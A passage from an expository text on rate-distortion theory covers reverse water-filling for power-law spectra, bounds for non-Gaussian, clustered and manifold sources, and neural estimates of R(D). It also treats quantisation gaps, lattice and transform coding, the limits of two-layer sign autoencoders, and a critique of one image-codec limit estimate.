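Many sources have no natural last component. For example, the variances might be λ_i = i^(−a) for i = 1, 2, 3, …, with a > 1 so that the total variance is finite. *Waterfilling Theorems for Linear Time-Varying Channels and Related Nonstationary Sources* (2015) notes that reverse water-filling applies unchanged to infinitely many components, because only finitely many variances exceed any positive level.

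Let k be the number of active components, so that θ is about k^(−a). The error has two parts. The active components contribute kθ, or about k^(1−a), and the inactive ones contribute the tail of the spectrum, about k^(1−a)/(a − 1). Together,

D ≈ a/(a − 1) · k^(−(a−1)).

The rate is the sum of (a/2) ln(k/i) over the active components. By Stirling's approximation, ln k! is close to k ln k − k, so

R ≈ (a/2) k nats.

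The active components thus receive a/2 nats each on average, however many there are. A small increase in rate goes almost entirely to components that are already active, but when the rate grows tenfold, about three quarters of the added bits go to components that had none before. Eliminating k gives

D ≈ a/(a − 1) · (2R/a)^(−(a−1)),

so the error falls as R^(−(a−1)).

For a = 2, the error is about 2/R, with R in nats. Exact sums agree closely: a water level with 100 active components takes 140 bits and leaves an error of 0.020, and one with 1,000 takes 1,436 bits and leaves 0.0020. Reducing the error tenfold thus takes about ten times as many bits. With only three components, the error eventually falls exponentially, and each tenfold reduction takes only about 5 more bits. The variances of Brownian motion over a fixed interval fall as i^(−2), so it follows the a = 2 law. A flatter spectrum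 requires an even larger increase in bits for the same reduction in error. At a = 1.5, halving the error takes four times as many bits.

Polyanskiy and Wu mention an observation by the statistician David Donoho about how many balls of a given radius are needed to cover a set of smooth functions. The logarithm of this number closely parallels the rate-distortion function of smooth Gaussian processes, although the covering problem involves no probability.

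A power-law spectrum also keeps equal noise wasteful however small the noise becomes. With finitely many components, the waste disappears as the noise shrinks, because every variance is eventually far above it, but with a power law, infinitely many components always lie well below the noise level. Each of them takes a fraction of a bit where the best code gives it none, and together these fractions remain a fixed share of the total rate. For a = 2, replacing the sums by integrals shows that the noisy encoder needs π²/8 times the optimal rate when the noise is small, or about 23 per cent more bits for the same error.

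## What does the Gaussian formula say about data that are not Gaussian?

Reverse water-filling uses only the covariance matrix of a source. For a Gaussian source with zero mean, that matrix determines the whole distribution, so the formula gives R(D) exactly. Under squared error, no other distribution with the same covariance requires more bits than the Gaussian, so the formula gives an upper bound on its R(D), though the true value can be far lower.

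### The Gaussian is the hardest source with its covariance

We can rotate any source with mean zero and covariance Σ to its components Y_i, which are uncorrelated but may depend on one another in other ways. We then apply the test channel that is optimal for the Gaussian, which sets Ŷ_i = (1 − θ/λ_i)Y_i + N_i for each active component, where N_i is Gaussian noise with variance θ(1 − θ/λ_i), and Ŷ_i = 0 for the others.

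The error of this map depends only on variances, so it is the same as for a Gaussian source: θ for an active component and λ_i for an inactive one. The rate, counted over the active components, is

I(Y; Ŷ) = h(Ŷ) − h(N).

The noise term is the same as before. Each Ŷ_i has variance λ_i − θ, and among all vectors with given variances, independent Gaussian variables have the largest differential entropy. Hence

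I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ Σ ½ log₂[(λ_i − θ) / (θ(1 − θ/λ_i))] = Σ ½ log₂(λ_i/θ).

R(D) is the minimum rate over all maps with error at most D, so it cannot exceed the rate of this one. Any source with component variances 4, 1 and 0.25 therefore needs at most 2 bits for a total error of 1.25. It may need fewer if its components are not Gaussian or depend on one another, and a map suited to the source may reduce the rate further.

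### How much a different shape can save

The bound in the other direction comes from the entropy argument for one Gaussian variable. The steps I(X; X̂) ≥ h(X) − h(X − X̂) and h(X − X̂) ≤ ½ log₂(2πeD) never used the shape of the source, so for any variable with a density,

R(D) ≥ h(X) − ½ log₂(2πeD).

This is the *Shannon lower bound*. Write KL for the relative entropy of the source from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which equals ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − h(X). Polyanskiy and Wu then put the two bounds together:

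½ log₂(σ²/D) − KL ≤ R(D) ≤ ½ log₂(σ²/D), for D below σ².

The gap between the upper and lower bounds on R(D) is the same at every error level D. As D goes to zero, R(D) approaches the lower bound under mild conditions, so the saving over the Gaussian formula approaches KL bits per draw. At a given D, R(D) equals the lower bound only if the source is the sum of Gaussian noise of variance D and an independent variable.

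For a vector with n coordinates, the Shannon lower bound is h(X) − (n/2) log₂(2πeD/n). It assumes equal errors in all directions, so it is too low even for a Gaussian once a component is inactive. In the running example at D = 1.25, it gives 1.89 bits, while the true rate is 2 bits. A sharper bound that keeps the water level θ is that R(D) is at least the water-filling rate minus KL, now measured from the Gaussian with the same covariance. The proof repeats the relative-entropy step from the one-variable case, with a comparison density q(y | ŷ) that is Gaussian around ŷ_i with variance θ for each active component. For an inactive component, it is the Gaussian density of Y_i multiplied by exp((2y_iŷ_i − ŷ_i²)/(2θ)), whose integral is at most 1 because λ_i ≤ θ. The average of ln q then depends only on the variances and the total error, and the KL term accounts for everything else about the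 source.

For a uniform variable at D = σ²/16, the Gaussian formula gives 2 bits. The relative entropy is ½ log₂(2πe/12), about 0.25 bits, so R(D) lies between about 1.75 and 2 bits. A simple code achieves this distortion with 2 bits by dividing the interval into four equal cells and sending the cell number. No code can achieve the lower bound at any positive D, because a variable confined to an interval cannot have an independent Gaussian component.

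A variable that takes the values σ and −σ with equal probability behaves quite differently. One bit describes it with no error, while the Gaussian formula grows without limit as D shrinks and already exceeds 1 bit when D falls below σ²/4. The lower bound is no help here, because the variable has no density and KL is infinite. The exact function is

R(D) = 1 − H₂((1 − √(1 − D/σ²))/2),

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At D = σ²/16 this is 0.88 bits, less than half of the Gaussian figure. Near zero rate, though, the two curves have the same slope. The Gaussian formula is a good guide to the first fraction of a bit for this source and a useless one at high precision.

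### Sources that fall into clusters

Real data often lie between these cases, with several separate clusters and some continuous variation inside each. Suppose two winds alternate at random at the weather station. The temperature deviation is Gaussian with variance 1 under either wind, but its mean is 3 under the south wind and −3 under the north wind. The total variance is 10, so the formula gives 2.66 bits at D = 0.25. Sending the wind direction takes 1 bit and describing the reading within its cluster takes another, so 2 bits are enough.

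Wang and Gündüz ask what the label really costs when the encoder sees only the reading. Call the label T. If both sides knew T at no cost, the best code would fill all clusters to one shared water level, and its rate R(D | T) cannot exceed R(D). In the other direction,

R(D) ≤ R(D | T) + I(X; T).

The label thus takes I(X; T) bits, which is less than its entropy whenever clusters overlap. The encoder reaches this rate by drawing a label at random, with the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the reading. For example, a deviation of 0.5 gets the label "south" 95 per cent of the time. The drawn label and the reading have the same joint distribution as the real wind and the reading, so the readings that share a label are exactly Gaussian, and water-filling applies to them unchanged. A hard classifier, which always picks the most likely cluster, would cut both bell curves off at zero, and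 the readings that share a label would no longer be Gaussian.

A technique called *channel simulation* reduces the bits needed for the label. The encoder and decoder share a stream of random numbers, and the encoder sends just enough bits for the decoder to obtain a label with the right distribution. Over long blocks, this takes I(X; T) bits per draw. With the winds at ±3, that is 0.99 bits, for a total of 1.99. Clusters matter for compression when they are far apart compared with their width. With the winds at ±1, they overlap heavily and the label takes only 0.49 bits. The total at D = 0.25 is then 1.49 bits, almost the same as the 1.5 bits that the Gaussian formula gives for the total variance of 2.

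Wang and Gündüz prove that this two-stage code is optimal whenever the error per dimension is below the smallest variance inside any cluster. The Shannon lower bound is then exact at nonzero error, not only in the limit of zero error. For a single variable, the code stops being optimal as soon as the error exceeds that smallest variance. For vectors, whether the code can remain optimal above this threshold is an open question.

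At very low rates the scheme fails because it always uses bits to encode the label, while R(D) falls to zero. Wang and Gündüz show that in this region, reducing the total error by a small amount δ takes about δ/(2τ²) nats, and that a code with two codewords attains this. The constant τ² is the largest value of (2/|u|²) ln E exp(uᵀX) over all nonzero vectors u. For a Gaussian it equals the largest component variance. For a mixture it can be larger, for example when a small cluster lies far from the rest, and the first bits then remove more error than the Gaussian formula predicts.

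### Sources on curves

The formula fails most severely when a source has many active components but a single random number determines all of them. *Neural Networks Optimally Compress the Sawbridge* (Wagner and Ballé, 2020) studies such a source. The *sawbridge* is a random function on the interval from 0 to 1 that rises with slope 1, drops by 1 at a random time U, and continues to rise. The value of U determines the entire function.

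It has the same covariance as a Brownian bridge, which is Brownian motion tied to zero at both ends. The component variances are therefore 1/(π²k²) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and no linear decoder can reproduce the function from a finite number of linear measurements. By the power-law calculation for a = 2, the Gaussian formula gives about 0.29/D bits when D is small.

The best code for a single draw divides the range of U into M equal cells and sends the cell number. Its error is 1/(6M), so the rate at error D is close to log₂(1/(6D)). Wagner and Ballé measure rate by the entropy of the message because practical encoders compress one draw at a time. R(D) cannot exceed this rate.

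Component k of the sawbridge is −√(2λ_k) cos(πkU), where λ_k is its variance. The components are uncorrelated, but they are all functions of the same U, so a code that describes them separately wastes bits by sending the same information repeatedly. Wagner and Ballé prove that the rate of a standard code of this kind, which rounds each component and compresses it on its own, grows in proportion to 1/D.

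*Do Neural Networks Compress Manifolds Optimally?* (Bhadane, Wagner and Ballé, 2022) adds two sources whose hidden variable is a position on a loop. One is a uniformly random point on a circle of radius 1. The other, the *ramp*, is the function t − ½ on the unit interval, shifted cyclically by a random amount. The table shows the error when the hidden variable is divided into M equal cells, using 4 bits (M = 16) and 10 bits (M = 1,024), and the number of bits the Gaussian formula gives for the same covariance and error.

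| Source | Error with 4 bits | Gaussian formula (bits) | Error with 10 bits | Gaussian formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.0128 | 6.3 | 0.0000031 | 18.3 |
| Sawbridge | 0.0104 | 24.2 | 0.000163 | 1,789 |
| Ramp | 0.0101 | 22.3 | 0.000163 | 1,784 |

For data on a circle, the Gaussian formula includes two free directions although the data have only one, so its rate grows about twice as fast as the true rate as precision increases. For the sawbridge and the ramp, the number of active components also grows with precision, so the ratio of the formula's rate to the true rate grows without bound.

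Trained networks find the short description of the sawbridge. Wagner and Ballé sampled each function at 1,024 points and trained an encoder and a decoder, each with three layers, to minimise a weighted sum of entropy and squared error. The trained codes lay essentially on the optimal curve, even with one latent. Linear codes trained in the same way needed more and more latents as the rate rose. Only the decoder has to be nonlinear in this case. A linear encoder with a nonlinear decoder did as well as the fully nonlinear code, because a linear map can compute the integral of the sawbridge, which is U − ½.

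On the circle, networks with one latent fell short of the ideal at high rates. The ideal encoder outputs the angle, which has to jump somewhere from its highest value back to its lowest. A network computes a continuous function, so the trained encoder approximated the jump with a steep slope, at about 4.5 radians in one run. Points on the slope received the same codes as points elsewhere on the circle, so the decoder could not distinguish them. At low rates, the rounding error hides this problem. Smaller training batches and a fixed training set made it worse because fewer training points fell on the slope to make it steeper.

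Adding a second latent fixed the problem for the circle. With enough training, the network used one latent to encode a single bit for which half of the circle the point is in, and the other to encode the fine position. The same change helped little with the ramp. The ramp's encoder has an easy task, since the value of the function at any fixed time reveals the shift, but the decoder has to produce a jump. Bhadane and colleagues suggest that the problem may matter for images, where features such as the orientation of an edge also run around a loop, but their sources are synthetic and they did not measure the effect on photographs.

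### Estimating R(D) from samples

For photographs or speech, nobody knows the distribution, so researchers have to estimate R(D) from examples. The classical method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, alternates between improving the map from source to reconstruction and improving the distribution of reconstructions. It works on finite lists of values, and a grid over many dimensions is far too large to store. Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti (2022), in *Neural Estimation of the Rate-Distortion Function With Applications to Operational Source Coding*, show the result of using the data as the grid. With the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST set as both source and reconstructions, the curve reaches zero error at log₂ 60,000, or 15.9 bits, which is just the number of bits needed to identify one image in the list.

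Their own estimator, NERD, replaces the grid with a neural network that turns random noise into reconstructions. It rests on the identity

R(D) = min over Q, max over s ≥ 0, of −sD − E ln E_{X̂∼Q} exp(−s|X − X̂|²),

in nats, where Q is the distribution of reconstructions, the outer average is over the source, and the best s is the steepness of the curve at D. Training adjusts the network to lower this value. Restricting Q to what a network can produce can only raise the minimum, so with exact averages the result is an upper bound.

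Lei and colleagues checked the method against reverse water-filling on a Gaussian source with 20 components, whose variances fall as 4e^(−k/16). The estimate was accurate below 10 bits and unstable above that, because the program computes the inner average over a finite number M of reconstructions, which limits the estimated rate to log₂ M. With the 40,000 samples they used for small images, the limit is 15.3 bits. *Estimating Rate-Distortion Functions Using the Energy-Based Model* (2025) draws its reconstructions from a learned energy function instead of a generator network, but its rate formula uses the same kind of sample average and so has the same limit. On MNIST, a similar set of clothing images and photographs of house numbers, Lei and colleagues found that ordinary neural compressors came within several bits of the estimated curve.

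In *Towards Empirical Sandwich Bounds on the Rate-Distortion Function*, Yang and Mandt (2021) avoid the ceiling for the upper bound. They train a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and decoder with a noisy code, and compute its rate as the average relative entropy between the code for each input and one fixed distribution over codes. This rate is never less than the mutual information, so every trained model gives a point on or above R(D). When both distributions are Gaussian, the relative entropy has an explicit formula, so computing it doesn't require a large sample. On a Gaussian source with 1,000 dimensions, the method recovered the water-filling curve, provided the code had at least as many latents as the source had dimensions.

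The lower bound is much harder, since it has to rule out every possible code. Yang and Mandt use a dual form of the problem. Choose a slope s and any positive function g for which E[exp(−s|X − y|²)/g(X)] is at most 1 for every possible reconstruction y. Then

R(D) ≥ −E ln g(X) − sD nats.

A network represents g, but checking the condition means finding the worst y in the whole space. The estimate of that worst case is biased, and in the Gaussian experiments the number of samples needed to correct the bias appeared to grow exponentially with the dimension. The bound was already loose at 16 dimensions. Its tightness depends on the number of ways in which the data vary rather than the number of coordinates, so a two-dimensional source embedded in up to 1,000 dimensions still gave tight bounds.

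Yang and Mandt could therefore bound R(D) from above and below for realistic images that vary in few ways. They used a network that generates pictures of dogs, 128 pixels on each side, and let only four of its noise inputs vary. At a mean squared error of 0.001 per pixel value, R(D) was between about 4 and 8 nats (6 to 12 bits) per picture, even though each picture has 49,152 coordinates. A neural compressor's rate was roughly within a factor of two of this range. JPEG, which uses a fixed linear transform, needed orders of magnitude more bits, and its rate-distortion curve did not change when the number of varying inputs fell from four to two.

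For natural photographs, only the upper bound is informative. On the 24 test images of the Kodak set, its image quality was on average 1.1 dB higher than that of the best compressors of 2021 at the same rate. Zhang and Liu (2025) tightened the bound in *The Gap Between Principle and Practice of Lossy Image Coding* by using larger networks and optimising separately for each image. At equal quality, their bound is 35 per cent below the bit rate of VTM, the reference software of the H.266 video standard. An earlier estimate that they cite gave 30 per cent, and their best working compressor saves 24 per cent. The bound kept falling as the networks grew, though by smaller steps, so the true R(D) of photographs may be lower still. *A Theoretical Framework for Rate-Distortion Limits in Learned Image Compression* (2026) adds that most such estimators produce a single overall curve, which gives little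 information about which part of a compressor wastes bits.

These comparisons are with working compressors, so the distance from the Gaussian formula has to be inferred. For the dog pictures it is probably large. Under the formula, a component whose variance is four times the water level needs 1 bit, so a dozen such components would need 12 bits, or about 8.3 nats, which already exceeds the upper estimate of 8 nats. The evidence for photographs is less direct. Bhadane and colleagues point out that linear-transform codes are close to optimal for stationary Gaussian sources, and that neural compressors outperform them on images even when distortion is measured by squared error. The networks must be exploiting structure that the covariance matrix does not contain, but nobody has yet reliably estimated the amount of that structure in bits.

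## How close can a practical encoder come to the bound?

The codes that reach the rate-distortion function are far too large to store or search. Most practical encoders instead round each number separately and pass the results to a lossless compressor. For a Gaussian variable, this takes about a quarter of a bit more per number than the bound at all but very low rates. With several components, an encoder also needs the right directions to encode along and the right division of bits among them, and a neural network has to learn both from data.

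### The cost of rounding

A *uniform quantiser* divides the line into cells of equal width Δ and records only the number of the cell containing each value. An *entropy coder* then stores the cell numbers losslessly, with shorter codes for more frequent cells. Over many draws, it uses about as many bits per draw as the entropy of the cell number.

If the cells are narrow, the density p(x) hardly changes within a cell. The error is then close to uniform over an interval of width Δ, so D = Δ²/12. The cell around x has probability p(x)Δ, and the entropy of the cell number is about

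−∫ p(x) log₂(p(x)Δ) dx = h(X) − log₂ Δ = h(X) − ½ log₂(12D).

The Shannon lower bound is h(X) − ½ log₂(2πeD), and R(D) approaches it as D shrinks. The difference is

½ log₂(2πe/12) ≈ 0.255 bits.

The terms that depend on the source cancel, so the gap is the same for every smooth density. At equal rates, rounding leaves 2πe/12 ≈ 1.42 times the smallest possible error, a loss of 1.53 dB. Koch and Vazquez-Vilar (2018) credit this result to Gish and Pierce, and derive a matching lower bound for quantising one number at a time, so no other method of that kind does better in the limit of small error.

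The 0.255-bit gap arises because rounding produces a uniform error, while the best code produces a Gaussian one. The gap equals the difference between the differential entropies of these two distributions at equal variance.

This holds even when the cells are not very narrow. If the weather station rounds readings of variance 1 to whole units, the cell numbers have an entropy of 2.10 bits. With the best output value for each cell, the error is 0.077. The bound for that error is 1.85 bits, so the gap is already 0.25 bits.

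The station's one-bit sign scheme, which has no entropy coder, wastes a similar amount. Its error is 0.363, for which the bound is 0.73 bits, so it uses 0.27 bits more than the bound. Entropy coding helps little at this rate. Cells of width 2.42, with one centred on zero, have an entropy of 1 bit and reduce the error only to about 0.35.

Entropy coding matters more at high rates. If all 2^R cells get R-bit labels, the smallest error for a Gaussian is about (π√3/2)σ²·2^(−2R), even when the cells are narrower where the density is higher. That is 2.72 times the bound, equivalent to a loss of 0.72 bits per sample. Entropy coding recovers 0.47 bits, and recovering the other 0.25 requires quantising several samples jointly.

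Rounding each number separately divides space into cubes. In a rounder cell of the same volume, points have a smaller mean squared distance from the centre. Let G be that mean squared distance per dimension, for a cell of volume 1. A cube has G = 1/12, and the gap for any cell shape is ½ log₂(2πeG). Identical rounder cells can fill space if their centres form a suitable *lattice*, a regular grid of points.

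| Cell | Numbers quantised together | Gap (bits per number) | Gap (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 1 | 0.255 | 1.53 |
| Regular hexagon | 2 | 0.227 | 1.37 |
| Cell of the E8 lattice | 8 | 0.146 | 0.88 |
| Cell of the Leech lattice | 24 | 0.084 | 0.51 |

With the best lattices, G approaches 1/(2πe) as the dimension grows, and the gap slowly shrinks to zero. Quantizing 24 numbers at a time still leaves a third of the gap that remains when they are quantized one at a time.

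### Rotate, allocate, quantise

For a source with several correlated coordinates, the classical method is *transform coding*. The encoder rotates the data, divides the bits among the new coordinates and quantises each one separately. *RDD* (2025), a paper on the trade-offs of lossy compression, notes that this method is the core of the image standards JPEG and JPEG 2000 because it requires little computation.

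At high rates, a coordinate with variance v coded with R bits has an error of c·v·2^(−2R), where c is 1.42 for rounding with entropy coding. If every coordinate gets R bits, the average error is c·2^(−2R) times the arithmetic mean of the variances. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change this average, because rotation preserves the total variance. The best allocation of the same total number of bits makes every error equal to c·2^(−2R) times the geometric mean of the variances. The *coding gain* is the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean, with the variances measured along the eigenvectors.

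In the running example, the variances 4, 1 and 0.25 have an arithmetic mean of 1.75 and a geometric mean of 1. The coding gain is therefore 1.75, or 2.43 dB, which lowers the rate needed for the same error by 0.40 bits per component, or 1.21 bits in total. Ignoring the common factor c, allocating two bits to each component gives errors of 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0156, which add up to 0.328. Allocating the same six bits as 3, 2 and 1 gives an error of 0.0625 for each component, which adds up to 0.1875.

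Most of this gain comes from the allocation. Without rotation, the three instruments have variances 2.5, 2.5 and 0.25, with a geometric mean of 1.16. Allocating bits by variance saves 0.89 bits over an equal split, and rotation saves the other 0.32 bits.

The eigenvectors are the best directions because the product of the variances is at least the determinant of Σ, with equality only when the coordinates are uncorrelated. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) proves the result for Gaussian sources at high rates. According to *Towards Optimality in Transform Coding* (2012), Huang and Schultheiss first showed that rotation to the eigenvectors, the *Karhunen–Loève transform*, is optimal for Gaussian sources with a very large bit budget. Goyal, Zhuang and Vetterli later extended the result to any bit budget.

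An encoder with an entropy coder can round every component with the same step instead of calculating the allocation. The errors come out nearly equal, and components with more variance automatically take more bits. At low rates, however, the resulting allocation differs from reverse water-filling. With a step of 2.45, the three components take 1.84, 0.98 and 0.12 bits and leave a total error of 1.02. Reverse water-filling reaches the same error with 1.69, 0.69 and 0 bits, nearly 0.6 bits fewer in total. Rounding uses some bits on the weakest component because its value occasionally falls outside the central cell.

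For data that are not Gaussian, the eigenvectors may be the wrong directions. *Matched Generators for the Karhunen–Loève Transform* (2026) explains that, at high rates, the best rotation minimises the sum of the coordinates' differential entropies, which depends on more than their variances. It cites a theorem by Effros, Feng and Zeger that the Karhunen–Loève transform is in general strictly worse than the best rotation for mixtures of Gaussians.

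Suppose a pair of numbers is drawn with equal probability from one of two Gaussians. One has variances 1 and 0.01 along the two axes, and the other has 0.01 and 1. The overall covariance matrix is 0.505 times the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector and covariance alone can't determine which rotation is best. But rotating by 45 degrees makes each coordinate exactly Gaussian, while each original coordinate has many values near zero and a few large ones. The original axes save at least 0.16 bits per coordinate compared with the rotated ones.

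### Networks that still round

Learned image codecs replace the rotation and its inverse with neural networks, but usually still round each latent to an integer. In training, they often add uniform noise instead of rounding, which makes them closely related to variational autoencoders. In *Approaching Rate-Distortion Limits in Neural Compression with Lattice Transform Coding*, Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti (2024) tested whether a flexible network can make up for this crude quantiser. They used vectors of independent Gaussian numbers, which have no correlations to exploit, so performance depends on the quantiser.

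The trained codec matched the best scalar quantiser with entropy coding on one-dimensional sources, and it did no better per dimension on higher-dimensional ones. In two dimensions the learned cells were squares, perhaps rotated, whereas the optimal cells are hexagons. Changing the depth, the width, the activation functions or the number of latents did not help.

A geometric argument suggests why. A smooth map is nearly linear over a small cell, and a linear map turns a square into a parallelogram, never a hexagon. Lei and colleagues cite a theorem that, at high rates and with the best smooth maps, the remaining gap depends only on the lattice in latent space. For integer rounding, the gap is 0.255 bits per dimension.

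They therefore replaced rounding with a search for the nearest point of a better lattice. Finding that point is hard for lattices in general, but fast algorithms exist for the well-known ones up to 24 dimensions. The codec matched the optimal quantiser for pairs of numbers when it used hexagonal cells, and it came very close to the optimum in four and eight dimensions. The Leech lattice reduced the gap further. On real speech data with 33 coordinates, better lattices helped at rates above about 7 bits.

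An image is already a long block, so encoding several images together would gain almost nothing. Lei and colleagues cite a general result that the best code for a single draw needs at most log₂(R(D) + 1) + 5 bits more than R(D). For a patch of 256 by 256 pixels at one bit per pixel, that is at most 21 extra bits on top of 65,536, or 0.00032 bits per pixel. If a codec uses far more bits than R(D) on images, the cause must be how it encodes each image.

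*SoftBinary Coding* (Ozyilkan, Sriramu and colleagues, 2026) does not use rounding. For the Gaussian source, its network turns each draw into up to 32 probabilities, each of which governs one random bit. The encoder then sends the bits to the decoder using channel simulation, the shared-randomness technique that can convey a cluster label in few bits. General channel simulation methods take time exponential in the block length N, but for binary outputs, a method built on *polar codes*, a family of error-correcting codes, takes time proportional to N log N.

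On independent Gaussian numbers, this scheme came closer to the rate-distortion function than both the Leech-lattice codec and trellis-coded quantisation, the standard low-complexity method for decades. It also worked on the circle and the ramp, where continuous networks fail because of the jumps. But the scheme still needs a long block. The network handles one draw at a time, while the simulation works on 2²³ bits at once, which come from at least 262,000 draws. Training also becomes computationally demanding for sources with many dimensions, and Ozyilkan and colleagues leave images to future work.

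### A network with one-bit latents

These comparisons are experimental. For one very simple autoencoder, the best possible error is a theorem. Shevchenko, Kögler and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods*, study the model

x̂ = A sign(Bx).

The input x has d coordinates. The encoder computes n weighted sums of them, the entries of Bx, and keeps only their signs, so the code has n bits. The decoder is a matrix A. The rate is r = n/d bits per coordinate, and the error is also measured per coordinate.

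For independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1 and r ≤ 1, no choice of A and B has an error below

1 − (2/π) r.

The network reaches this value exactly when the rows of B are orthogonal and A is a multiple of Bᵀ. If the rows have length 1, the multiple is √(2/π), or 0.798. The best network of this kind rotates the source, sends one sign for each of n directions and outputs 0.798 or −0.798 along each. At r = 1, this is the weather station's sign scheme applied to rotated data, with the same error of 0.363.

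The rows have to be orthogonal because the signs of correlated sums are partly redundant. Two orthogonal rows let the decoder recover 2 × 2/π = 1.27 units of variance, but it recovers only 1.19 if the rows have an inner product of 0.5.

Above one bit per coordinate, there are more rows than dimensions, so the rows cannot all be orthogonal. The lower bound becomes 1 − r/(r + π/2 − 1), and suitable random matrices approach it as d grows.

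| Bits per coordinate | Best two-layer error | Rate-distortion limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.682 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0039 |

At high rates, doubling the number of bits only halves the network's error, while the limit falls exponentially.

Shevchenko and colleagues also prove that training finds the optimum for r below 1. If A is tied to a multiple of Bᵀ, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges whenever the rows of B are linearly independent at the start. If A is not tied to B, and each step refits A exactly by linear regression, ordinary gradient descent from random Gaussian weights converges with high probability when d is large. In simulations with d = 100, training also reached the bound for r above 1.

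The gap to the rate-distortion limit comes from the encoder, which takes one sign at a time, whereas an optimal encoder searches for the codeword closest to the whole input. Better training would not close this gap. For r ≤ 1, a better decoder would not help either, because if B is a random rotation with some rows removed, no decoder does better than the matrix A. Above one bit per coordinate, a more elaborate decoder would narrow the gap but still not reach R(D).

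When the coordinates have unequal variances, the best network follows a variant of water-filling. It uses at most n directions, starting with those of largest variance, and weights each by how far its standard deviation exceeds a common threshold. Directions below the threshold get zero weight. Shevchenko and colleagues prove this only for tied weights, but free weights reached the same error in their simulations.

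For many copies of the running example encoded together at 2 bits per copy, their formula gives a total error of 1.89 per copy. Sending one sign for each of the two larger components would leave 2.07, and reverse water-filling leaves 1.25. The network has a lower error than the separate signs because each of its sums mixes components and can give more weight to the strongest. But it cannot allocate 1.5 bits to one component and 0.5 to another, as reverse water-filling does.

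### Why a linear decoder misses structure

On standard image sets, the errors of trained two-layer networks agreed closely with these Gaussian formulas. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same network gets the Gaussian error on data that are plainly not Gaussian, so the agreement does not imply that the images are nearly Gaussian once one knows their covariance.

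Their main example is a *sparse* Gaussian source. Each coordinate is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise Gaussian with variance 1/p, so the overall variance is 1. For r below 1 and large d, they prove that gradient descent ends at the error 1 − (2/π)r for any p. The encoder matrix also follows the same path during training as on ordinary Gaussian data. Each weighted sum runs over many coordinates, so the effect of the zeros averages out.

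With p = 0.1 and one bit per coordinate, a block code can record which coordinates are nonzero using 0.47 bits per coordinate, which leaves 5.3 bits for each nonzero value. The error is then about 0.0006, compared with 0.363 for the network.

Whether the network uses the structure depends on the distribution. Kögler and colleagues compare a random rotation with an encoder that takes the signs of n original coordinates. The sign encoder has an error of 1 − r(E|x|)² per coordinate, where x is one coordinate. Its error is lower than the random rotation's when E|x| exceeds √(2/π), the value for a Gaussian. Sparse Gaussian coordinates never meet this condition. Coordinates that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise ±1/√p meet it when p is above 2/π, about 0.64.

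In simulations with 200 coordinates, training switched from one solution to the other at this threshold. Above it, the error first fell to the Gaussian value, stayed there for a while and then dropped to the lower value. The comparison of the two encoders is proved, but it is a conjecture that training always ends at the better one.

The network can exploit sparsity that it would otherwise miss if the decoder applies the same nonlinear function f to each coordinate after the matrix A. With a random-rotation encoder, the output of A behaves like the true value, scaled down, plus Gaussian noise. The best f returns the average true value given this noisy output, so it pulls small outputs towards zero, where many of the true values are. For sparse Gaussian data, this lowers the error at every p between 0 and 1. For coordinates that are 0 or ±1/√p, at one bit per coordinate, it helps only up to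 a p of about 0.67. Above that, training ends at the encoder that takes the signs of the original coordinates, and f does not lower the error.

A three-layer decoder modelled on an iterative estimation algorithm came close to the lowest error any decoder can reach with that encoder. A deep, fully connected decoder, however, did no better than the single function f, probably because it is hard to train. On Gaussian data, by contrast, additional decoding layers bring no gain because the data has no further structure for them to use.

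### Water-filling inside an image codec

*A Theoretical Framework for Rate-Distortion Limits in Learned Image Compression* uses reverse water-filling to estimate how far full-size codecs are from their limit. It starts with a common design in which a second network, the *hyperprior*, predicts a variance for each latent, and the entropy coder uses these variances to choose code lengths. The method replaces the codec's components with idealised ones and measures how much the rate falls.

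For each image, the encoder computes latents yₙ. An optional network predicts each latent from its neighbours; when it is used, the prediction error replaces yₙ in the steps below. The method treats yₙ² as the latent's variance, and reverse water-filling over these variances sets an error Dₙ for each latent. The method then multiplies yₙ by √(1 − Dₙ/yₙ²), the first factor of the Gaussian test channel, adds Gaussian noise of variance Dₙ and passes the result to the decoder. The rate is the average of ½ log₂(yₙ²/Dₙ).

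The paper compares the rate for rounding a single latent to integers with the water-filling rate at the same error, 1/12. For large variances, rounding takes the familiar 0.254 bits more. The difference is largest near a variance of 1/12, where water-filling assigns the latent no bits but the paper's formula for rounding still gives about 0.39. Smooth regions such as sky produce many such latents, so rounding them all wastes bits.

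The complete method takes a trained codec and trains it for another 200,000 steps on 100,000 photographs. On the Kodak test images, better variances and the Gaussian channel each lowered the rate-distortion curve, and using both lowered it more. Predicting latents from their neighbours lowered it further. The final curve lies below the curves of working codecs and below earlier estimates of R(D), including Yang and Mandt's upper bound. The paper presents it as a close approximation to the theoretical limit.

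There are good reasons to doubt that the curve is a floor for working codecs, as the paper describes it. The formula ½ log₂(σ²/D) is exact only for a Gaussian latent, and the paper's appendix acknowledges that it has no term for the divergence between the latents' real distribution and a Gaussian. The appendix defends the formula as a cautious estimate because a Gaussian needs the most bits for a given variance. But that would make the curve an upper bound, and a good codec could fall below it.

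The method's variance estimates undermine even the upper bound. The Gaussian argument requires the average of y² over many draws, but the method uses the square of the single value it is about to encode. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log y² is less than the logarithm of the average. For a Gaussian latent with variance far above the water level, the average of ½ log₂(y²/D) is 0.92 bits below the correct rate. The method also does not count the bits needed to send y² to the decoder, which does not know it, although y² determines the latent up to its sign.

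The estimated curve can therefore fall below the true rate-distortion function, where no code can operate. If a curve lies below earlier estimates, that is not evidence that it is more accurate, and some of the apparent room for improvement in image codecs may come from the missing bits. The 0.254 bits lost by rounding do not depend on this choice of variance.

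## Why does a variational autoencoder leave some latents unused?

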